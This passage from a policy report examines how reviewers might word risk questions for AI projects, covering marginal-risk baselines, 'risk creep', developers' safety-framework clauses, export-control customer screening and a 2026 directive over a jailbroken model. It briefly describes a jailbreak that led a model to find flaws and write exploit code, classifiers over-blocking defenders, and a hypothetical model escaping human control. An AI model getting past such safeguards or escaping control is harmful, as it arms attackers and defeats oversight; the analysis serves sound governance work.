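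Comparing against a fixed past date gives nearly the same result. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The company defines this threshold by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

A developer can also compare a new model with the last one it built. This is convenient because the developer has both models and can give them the same tests. Finally, it can compare the new model with a competitor's, or with the most dangerous model already available from anyone.

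The choice of baseline can change the answer greatly. If an attacker's chance of success is 1% without AI, 8% with the best public model and 9% with the new one, the new model's uplift is eight points over no AI or one point over the best public model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency and adds human performance to the baselines in use. A claim of "low marginal risk" therefore means little unless the developer names the baseline.

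### How a moving baseline drifts

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, each new release adds one percentage point, and reviewers will tolerate an increase of up to two points.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Added to the previous release | Added to a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 point: pass | 1 point: pass |
| 2 | 3% | 1 point: pass | 2 points: pass |
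| 3 | 4% | 1 point: pass | 3 points: fail |
| 10 | 11% | 1 point: pass | 10 points: fail |

If reviewers compare each model with the previous release, all ten can pass without anyone cheating, even though together they raise the attacker's chance of success elevenfold. If reviewers use the fixed baseline instead, the third release fails.

The same rule could allow a larger increase, because a tolerance of two points per release lets ten releases add 20 points, raising the chance from 1% to 21%. Ten releases would take only a year if five companies each released two models a year and compared them with the best model available. A developer whose next model would add three points could also pass by releasing it in two stages that add 1.5 points each.

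The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, called this "risk creep" in a June 2025 report. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that comparing new models with existing ones could let total risk grow exponentially, and it rejects the practice outright for successive open-weight releases. Being strict about those releases is sensible because a developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

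The Forum argues that a developer that holds to a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if cheaper laboratory equipment raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, reviewers who compared the next model with the world of 2023 would wrongly attribute those two percentage points to the model. They can avoid this error by using a baseline that combines the AI of 2023 with today's conditions in every other respect.

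The loss of information is harder to avoid. In the table, every release from the third onwards fails against the fixed baseline, and so would a model that raised the attacker's chance to 60%. The answer to "Does it add more than two points to a world without AI?" soon becomes yes for every leading model, much as it does with capability thresholds. A fixed baseline shows whether the total added risk has become too large, while a current one shows which new project adds most to it. Reviewers who need to know both have to ask two questions, and they should ask for an estimate instead of a yes or no.

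### What the developers' wordings would flag

Developers rarely write "marginal uplift" into a threshold and leave it there. They use phrases whose baselines differ, sometimes within the same document.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 framework in 2026, covers only outcomes that are "net new". An outcome qualifies if, without general-purpose AI, it would not be possible at the same scale, for the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. The 2025 framework seems to have used a more permissive baseline, since the Frontier Model Forum described its "net new" outcomes that year as ones that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not achieve.

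Meta uses "net new" to decide which outcomes to worry about, and other phrases to rate a model. A model is High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's threat scenarios. It is Critical if its deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned setting. It is also Critical if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario. The 2025 framework had used "uniquely enable" for its thresholds generally, and defined it to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

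Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses different baselines for different decisions. Its misuse thresholds concern additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. But once a model crosses a threshold, Google may consider rivals when deciding how much protection is enough. For instance, it may recommend weaker security if the model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security.

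Williams and colleagues also quote the frameworks that Amazon and Microsoft published in February 2025. Amazon bases its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks on "material" uplift beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models.

The table applies these phrases to three invented models. The first lets beginners make a known weapon, which no earlier model did. The matching model has the same ability, but a rival's weakly protected public model already offers it. The cost-cutting model is the first to greatly reduce the cost of an attack that experts can already carry out.

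| Wording | First model | Matching model | Cost-cutting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Net new" outcome (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Substantially contribute" (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Uniquely enable" (Meta, 2025 definition) | Yes | No | Only if the scenario specifies the cost |
| "Material" uplift (Amazon) | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| "Marginal capability uplift" (Microsoft) | Yes | No, if the rival's model is open-weight | Yes |
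| "Meaningfully different" (Google) | Yes | No | Yes |

The wordings differ on whether a matching model from another company counts toward existing risk. In Amazon's phrase, "existing tools" may or may not include such a model. A few added words would settle it, such as "including AI models released after 2023" or "excluding all AI".

"Uniquely enable" is the narrowest phrase, and a question that uses it can miss dangerous models entirely. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker denied one could use the other, so neither is unique and the answer for both is no. Meta's use of "substantially contribute" for its High level avoids this problem, because a second model can contribute as much as the first.

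"Material", "substantial" and "meaningful" have no numerical threshold, so the reviewer must decide how large an addition has to be. The same is true of "substantial risk" in the American life-science policy. A developer could at least state the comparison in numbers, such as the share of beginners who complete a task with and without the model.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Code grants exemptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" when compared with another model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers may skip independent external evaluation if they can show, partly through benchmark results, that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's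 *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists a similar exemption from publishing summaries of safety reports.

Requiring the reference model to comply makes this comparison safer than allowing comparison with any model on the market, because a developer can't use a reckless rival's model as an excuse. Risk could still rise somewhat if each exempt model became the reference for the next, so the chain of comparisons should lead back to a model that outsiders have tested.

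The Code treats security differently. METR, an AI evaluation group, based its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. The template requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. The American export rule exempted weaker closed models on the same reasoning. Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing developers to make such comparisons with open models for security, but find it less clear whether a developer may also use competitors' models to judge its other safeguards.

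### When a rival's model becomes the baseline

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks as of October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

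OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model it judged a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the clause, before adjusting its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's model has reached the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, and must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework containing this clause the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

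Anthropic has changed its position more. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. Later versions widened the exception, and a rewrite in February 2026 separated what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

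The developers' reason deserves to be taken seriously, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to a rival if it offers an equally capable model without safeguards. The strict company then bears the burden of its safeguards while the world becomes hardly any safer. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

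But this argument justifies weaker safeguards only if the company knows that the rival's model is as capable and less protected. In 2025 Anthropic could not be sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, and a company knows much less about a competitor's model. Some safeguards are invisible from outside, and companies keep others secret. Commercial pressure also tempts a company to conclude that its rival's safeguards are worse.

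Attackers would also have to switch models easily. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find an open model too difficult to run. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a well-known model, its safeguards stop 90 of them, and 60 of those 90 get the same help from a rival. The safeguards still deny help to 30 people, and would make no difference only if all 90 switched. An attacker may also achieve more with two poorly protected models than with one, if the models have different strengths.

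The argument doesn't work at all for accidents. If a badly protected model with 100 million users gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million, it harms 100 people. If a second company with as many users lowers its safeguards to match, its model harms another 100. Williams and colleagues give a loss-of-control example in which one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and a second such model could double the risk.

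If applied strictly, OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would rule out most of these cases. Its other safeguard against a race is weaker than it looks, because a company can stay "more protective" than the least careful developer while giving up nearly all of its own protection. If every company with the same clause did this, the whole industry would end up just above the standard of its least careful member.

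Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay development until it does. It makes a similar promise to delay if it has a clear lead. Both promises apply only when the company has strong evidence about its rivals, so they are limited by the same shortage of information as the clauses that weaken safeguards. Anthropic still listed this July version of the policy as current on December 2, 2026.

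Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This decision will test the claim that one company can achieve little alone. It shows that a leading company can hold back without waiting for its competitors, but how much it lowers total risk will depend on whether rivals also pause and how many users, harmless or not, switch to their models.

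### Can a small addition excuse a large total?

A more basic objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't make a dangerous act acceptable. If a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, it isn't entitled to carry on just because another laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

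Arithmetic supports the objection. If five developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, and the fifth developer adds p × (1 − p)⁴ to the risk from the other four.

| Chance per developer | Total chance with five developers | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | 8.2 points |
| 80% | 99.97% | 0.13 points |

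A rule that accepted additions of less than one point would reject the fifth developer in the middle row and approve the one in the last row, which is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The last-row developer adds so little only because the other four already make a catastrophe almost certain. By the same reasoning, all five companies could each report a marginal risk of 0.13 points while together making disaster nearly certain. If the developers' methods were so alike that all five would fail together or not at all, the fifth would add no risk, however likely that failure was.

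Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine, but in some jurisdictions all five operators would still be liable.

The objection shows that a small marginal risk can't by itself justify going ahead, but the measure is still useful. When p is 1%, the five additions come to almost the whole total, so marginal risk is a fair way to divide responsibility. Even when the total is far too high, an office that can examine only a few projects needs to know which ones would make things worse. It can't use the total alone to decide whether to spend its time on the spelling tutor or the hacking agent.

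Using the same number both to rank projects and to approve them is a mistake. Anthropic's current policy partly separates these uses. The company says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is limited. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic partly justifies proceeding by its limited marginal contribution, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and an independent trust must both approve the report. These rules make the reasoning visible but set no limit on the combined risk. Alaga and Chen go a little further by recommending that developers prepare to reduce that risk by the time it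 becomes unacceptable.

### Wording the question for a single project

A university or a company's product team can't control how dangerous the best public model is, so the useful baseline for its review is what an outsider can already get. The form should identify that baseline precisely. One possible wording is "Which harmful tasks could someone complete using this project that they could not complete, or could complete only at more than twice the cost, using [named public model] and a search engine on [date]?"

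For the tutor, the answer is "none", because its users could use the public model directly. For the agent, it might be "find and exploit flaws in company networks without training". The limit of half the cost is arbitrary, but reviewers can argue about it using evidence, which is harder with a word like "material". Applicants would have to estimate many of the answers, because few projects can afford the uplift trials that large developers run.

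The baseline should leave out the institution's own earlier projects. Otherwise a research group could build a dangerous system in ten small steps, truthfully answer "none" each time because each step adds little to the one before, and have every step approved.

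## Asking who will use it and for what

A vaccine laboratory and an attacker may both want to know how a virus escapes immunity, and a model that can explain this to the laboratory can also explain it to the attacker. Questions about what the model can do have the same answer in both cases, as do questions about marginal uplift if the two users are equally skilled. Reviewers who want to help the laboratory and stop the attacker therefore have to ask who will use the model and for what.

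In cybersecurity, safeguards that don't account for who the user is can block legitimate work. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, whether to repair them or exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company protects its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous ones. A request to find security flaws could come from either side, so the classifiers block it. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, because some attackers disguise what they want. Defenders therefore lose a useful tool. A developer that knew which users were defenders could restore their access.

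Export-control offices have asked for decades who will use an export and for what. Their experience shows that these questions can work if the exporter can check the answers but are nearly useless otherwise.

### How an exporter screens a customer

American exporters of advanced technology go through roughly these steps:

1. They classify the item. Advanced AI chips, for example, have their own entries on the control list.
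2. They look up the destination, because many licence requirements depend on the country.
3. They check every party to the sale against government lists, such as the Entity List of foreign organisations that face special restrictions.
4. They find out what the customer will do with the item.
5. They look for red flags, which are signs that the customer's account may be false, and resolve them before shipping.

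The fourth step can override the first two. Under "catch-all" controls, an item that normally needs no licence may need one if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will serve a forbidden end use, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. Knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, interprets documents that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in May 2025 as preparation for prosecuting more cases based on high probability.

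The Bureau also forbids exporters to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning facts that would trigger a licence requirement. Without that rule, sellers could escape a requirement based on knowledge by asking no questions.

The knowledge standard is hard to apply to chips for training AI. A chip maker may sell to a cloud company that rents computing power to a developer, who trains a model that an army later uses. The catch-all controls may apply if the chip maker knows that the cloud company will train models for firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will serve a forbidden end use. Hughes Hubbard reads the phrase "for or on behalf of" such firms to mean "directly or indirectly", so the seller must judge the purpose of someone it has never dealt with.

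The Bureau can remove the doubt by privately notifying a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The government had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Red flags for advanced chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) lists eleven red flags for sellers of AI chips. The table groups them by what the seller has to examine.

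| What the seller examines | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Trading history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Or it did, but received far more afterwards. |
| Addresses | The address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use. The delivery address is unknown, or the seller can't establish where the customer or its parent company is based. The address matches or resembles that of a party on a government restriction list. The purchaser is in a place that requires a licence. |
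| Line of business | The company has almost no online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages. The recipient is a freight forwarder, bank or similar firm with no obvious need for many chips. The end user's premises are a law office, virtual office or shipping company. |
| Data centre | The data centre does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. |
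| Cloud customers | A cloud provider does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. |

None of the eleven warning signs depends on whether the customer says its purpose is peaceful. Most concern facts that a seller can look up, such as a company's address or its earlier orders. The last two apply when the customer won't or can't give its word.

The guidance also recommends seven due-diligence steps, some based on observable facts and others on declarations. Sellers should check when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. They should tell customers about the licence rules and obtain a signed certificate that names the end user and end use and rules out forbidden ones. They should ask the data centre to attest that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the equipment, and preferably confirm this through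 a site visit or an independent auditor. They should also find out whether the data centre can power more than 10 megawatts of servers containing these chips.

Electrical capacity is worth asking about because it is expensive to fake. Reviewers need to know which danger the question is meant to detect, though, because both low and high capacity can be cause for concern. A data centre with too little power for its chips is suspicious because the chips may be going somewhere else. One with 10 megawatts or more deserves extra scrutiny because it could rent a large amount of computing to a developer in China.

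Many honest companies will raise a red flag. An AI start-up founded in 2023 can't have received chips before October 2022, and it may well have a thin website and a virtual office. Suppose a smuggler is three times as likely as an honest buyer to raise any given flag. If four such flags were independent, together they would multiply the odds of smuggling by 3⁴ = 81, enough to raise a 1% chance to 45%. But the start-up raises all these flags because it is new, so the true figure is much lower. The seller would learn more from a different kind of fact, such as a data centre with no spare power, than from another sign that the company is new.

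Facts about addresses and electricity make some false stories harder to tell, though they don't reveal what anyone intends. Reviewers often can't expect more than that.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend important software. The government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

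Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before the company could supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg obtained the wording, which News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reprinted. American rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered users in Canada, foreign students in Boston and some of Anthropic's staff.

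The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government gave two reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. A partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Sacks said this gave a user a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account they imposed the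 control as a last resort after the company refused.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company argued that if every such finding led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The jailbreak therefore provided about zero marginal uplift over models that were already public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in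 that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting its position.

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Bringing back the version with fewer safeguards first was reasonable if the user's identity was the concern, because the government knew who would use Mythos but not who would use Fable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls completely, and Fable returned the next day. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

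Lawyers still disagree about whether the order was valid. The Bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the possible defence that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories can question a model millions of times and train their own on the answers. But the regulations do not treat merely potential access to a technology as releasing it. The Bureau's head later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

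### Did nationality track danger?

One argument for a worldwide order is that when a developer can't tell who is behind an account, blocking every foreign account is harder to evade than blocking a few countries. If Anthropic had blocked only users in China and Russia, an intelligence service could have opened an account through a company in a third country. Smugglers have moved chips that way, which is why the Bureau extended its chip controls beyond China.

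But being foreign is very weak evidence of working for a hostile intelligence service. Suppose 95% of a model's attackers and 80% of its honest users are foreign. These figures are invented, but most people in the world are not American, so the second can't be very low for a global product. The likelihood ratio of the answer "foreign" is 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, that answer raises the chance that a user is an attacker to about 1.2 in 100,000. A spy would lie if asked whether they work for the military intelligence of a listed country, although a truthful answer would separate users much better.

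The events of June also suggest that nationality was the wrong thing to ask about. The stated trigger for the order was a technique that an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. The order also cut off foreign defenders. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost its promised place in Anthropic's partner programme, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign employees could also have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

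The end of the dispute supports the same conclusion. On June 26 the government accepted foreign users if they worked for an approved organisation, so affiliation had replaced nationality as the test. Before June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government then allowed foreigners everywhere to use Fable again, which now had the same users as before but different safeguards.

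In practice the order didn't even separate users by nationality, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign and had to treat them all as foreign. Anyone who writes a question about users should first find out whether the person answering it has the information and, if not, how long they would need to get it.

An approved list has a different weakness if outsiders don't know how organisations get onto it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same time to some 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list was not public and there was no way to apply, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Outsiders could not judge whether these organisations had been asked a good question, because they did not know what the question was.

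### What applicants for Mythos have to show

Anthropic now screens users itself. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share one underlying model. The public can use Fable, whose safeguards limit work in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme for one of those fields.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and applicants need stronger proof for each higher one.

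| Tier | Permitted work | What applicants must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | Verified identity, a description of their security work, and an attestation to basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems in order to test them | The above, plus stronger security controls, background checks on staff, and evidence of real testing work |
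| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing |

Individuals can apply only for the first tier and need a government photo ID. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. At the Red Team tier, an established testing firm can qualify with one public credential, such as credit for recently discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or similar document. The US government helps review every application for the highest tier.

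Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with someone other than the applicant. A link to a public registry speeds up the review, while a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* similarly requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission. The last requirement lets a reviewer partly check the stated purpose. Studying tumour genetics is a plausible purpose for a cancer institute, but a property company would need to explain why it wants to study influenza.

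An honest applicant can still be a risk. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the chance that others could divert its access or legally compel it to share. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are about people other than the applicant, as are the chip seller's questions about a cloud company's clients.

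A developer can also reduce how much it needs to know about the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only a finished result, such as a suggested software patch. The customer can't instruct the model to write an attack, so the developer no longer has to trust each user with the model itself. It still needs to limit whose code the product will scan, because a malicious customer could learn something from a list of flaws.

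### Cheap answers and costly ones

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when a liar can make it as easily as an honest person. The answer to "Is your purpose legitimate?" is cheap talk. If every applicant, honest or malicious, says yes, the likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 100% = 1. Anthropic's programme bans "any request with stated malicious intent", which is a sensible rule, but it will catch only attackers who state their intent.

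An answer carries information when it is harder for a malicious applicant to give. Suppose 90% of honest applicants can show proof from an institution, such as an accreditation or a public record of their work, but only 5% of malicious ones can, by forging it or by working somewhere respectable. Then 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones fail to show proof, so failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5. Among a million applicants, with a base rate of one in 100,000, the results would be:

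| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 999,990 | 10 |
| Show proof and get access | 899,991 | 0.5 |
| Fail to show proof | 99,999 | 9.5 |

If the developer refuses everyone who lacks proof, only about one in 10,500 of the people it refuses is malicious. But the question works well at keeping malicious users out, reducing their expected number from 10 to 0.5.

The developer turns away about 10,500 honest applicants for each attacker it stops, so refusing them is justified only if the harm that one attacker would do exceeds the combined loss to all of them. A refused applicant to Anthropic's programme can still use the public models, which keeps that loss fairly small, but in June 2026 Fable's users lost the model entirely. The ratio also means that a reviewer shouldn't treat an applicant who lacks proof as a suspect, because the person is most likely a freelancer, or works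 for a young company or in a country with few accreditation bodies.

The 5% figure is the weakest part of the example, because rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme may apply again after seven days. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance each time, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of getting in (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The attempts would not be independent if the applicant kept using the same identity, because a reviewer could see the earlier applications.

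Some attackers can also supply any proof that a developer might require. Registering a company and waiting a year may deter a fraudster, but an intelligence service can do both easily, and it may control institutions whose credentials are genuine. Institutional proof is therefore most effective against amateurs and small criminal groups, and least effective against the foreign military-intelligence users that Lutnick's letter was about.

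### Asking about the user second

Questions about users work badly as the first item on a form, because a reviewer who relied on the answers alone would examine the wrong project. The public spelling tutor would fail nearly all of these questions, since its developer can't name its users or show that they belong to an institution. The hacking agent might do better if its only customer were a well-known bank.

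Companies that make DNA to order deal with this by comparing each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. US government guidance has recommended since 2010 that they screen customers too. When a sequence matches, the company looks into who the customer is and why they need it, and may contact their institution. Most orders match nothing dangerous, so most customers never have to justify their research. The check is weaker against a customer who splits a sequence among several suppliers, because each supplier sees only a part that looks harmless.

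A form for AI projects can use the same order. Only applicants whose system can attack live computer networks without a person approving each step would go on to a second item: "Name every organisation that will have access. For each, attach a record from a source you do not control showing that it does this kind of work." The spelling tutor's developer would not reach that item. The developer of a hacking agent built for a bank's testing team could answer it in an afternoon, but a developer selling one to anyone with a credit card could not.

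## Asking for a written case about setting and safeguards

The bank's testing team could run its hacking agent on an isolated copy of the bank's network, with an engineer watching and ready to stop it. It could also run the agent on the live network over a weekend, with nobody watching and copies of the model on staff laptops. The weekend plan is far more dangerous, but questions about the agent's abilities, its users and their purpose get the same answers for both plans.

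Reviewers could instead ask the applicant for a written case that the project is safe enough. The danger depends on how the developer releases the system, who can reach it, what safeguards surround it and whether anyone can undo the release. These features affect one another. Monitoring helps stop misuse of a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it does nothing once anyone can download the weights. A filter on users' requests matters a lot for a public chatbot and very little for an agent that no outsider can instruct. An applicant could truthfully tick "monitoring" and "filter" in all of these cases. Four features that are each present or absent give 16 combinations, and a form would need a rule for every one. In a written case, the applicant has to explain only the combination that the project will use.

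A written case also shifts the burden of proof to the applicant, who has to give reasons for going ahead, whereas a checklist leaves the reviewer to find a reason to stop the project. The applicant may notice a problem while writing, when it is still easy to fix.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Ethics boards at American universities protect the people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and many boards decline to review AI projects that involve no human participants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford University tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which covers risks to society. Researchers must complete the review before a large AI funding programme at the university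 releases their grant money.

Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes the most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, sets out principles for reducing those risks, and explains how the research design applies those principles. For example, a team building an AI system to keep students enrolled might realise that the system could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could then recruit a colleague who studies marginalised students and test whether the system works equally well for different groups.

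The funder judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history then reads the statements. The panel can approve a project, return it with comments, ask for a conversation or, rarely, reject it.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small "seed" grants. It sent back all the large proposals and 29% of the seed proposals at least once, or about 16 of the 41. That is a far higher rate than at the life-science journals, but the panel was looking for many more kinds of harm. Dual use was one of its four most common concerns, along with harm to minority groups, missing stakeholders and unrepresentative data.

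Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. People from outside the ESR and the funding programme carried out the follow-up interviews, which should have made criticism easier. But the researchers' opinions don't show that the projects became safer, and there was no comparison group of similar, unreviewed projects. The results also provide little evidence of how well the process separates dangerous projects from safe ones. Every large proposal was sent back, so that step did not distinguish the riskiest from the rest.

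The interviewees also wanted more help and structure for thinking through ethical issues. This suggests that people writing from scratch would like some questions to guide them, which is awkward for a method meant to replace lists of questions.

### Impact statements and the checklist that replaced them

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried a lighter requirement in 2020, when it asked authors to include a statement of broader impacts in every paper. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist that includes an item on whether authors have discussed possible negative effects. Bernstein and colleagues object that conference requirements take effect only at the end of a project, after researchers have chosen their data and models. The checklist item is also a poor review question because it covers only what the paper discusses, so an author can truthfully answer yes whether the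 work is dangerous or harmless.

Open questions can also get very limited answers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health, societal or other impacts of their work, and any ethical concerns. Very few mentioned environmental impacts, and none mentioned future effects on society.

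In Stanford's process, an applicant who leaves out the risks to society can expect the panel to ask about them, and receives no money until they reply. CASBS, a Stanford research centre for the behavioural sciences, says that tying the review to funding also brings in everyone, not just researchers who already care about the subject. After running the process for five years, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues urged the US National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grants.

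### How a developer argues that a model is safe

AI developers have borrowed a more formal kind of written case, called a safety case, from industries such as nuclear power and railways. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It describes a threat, lists claims that, if all true, would make the threat unlikely, and gives evidence for each claim.

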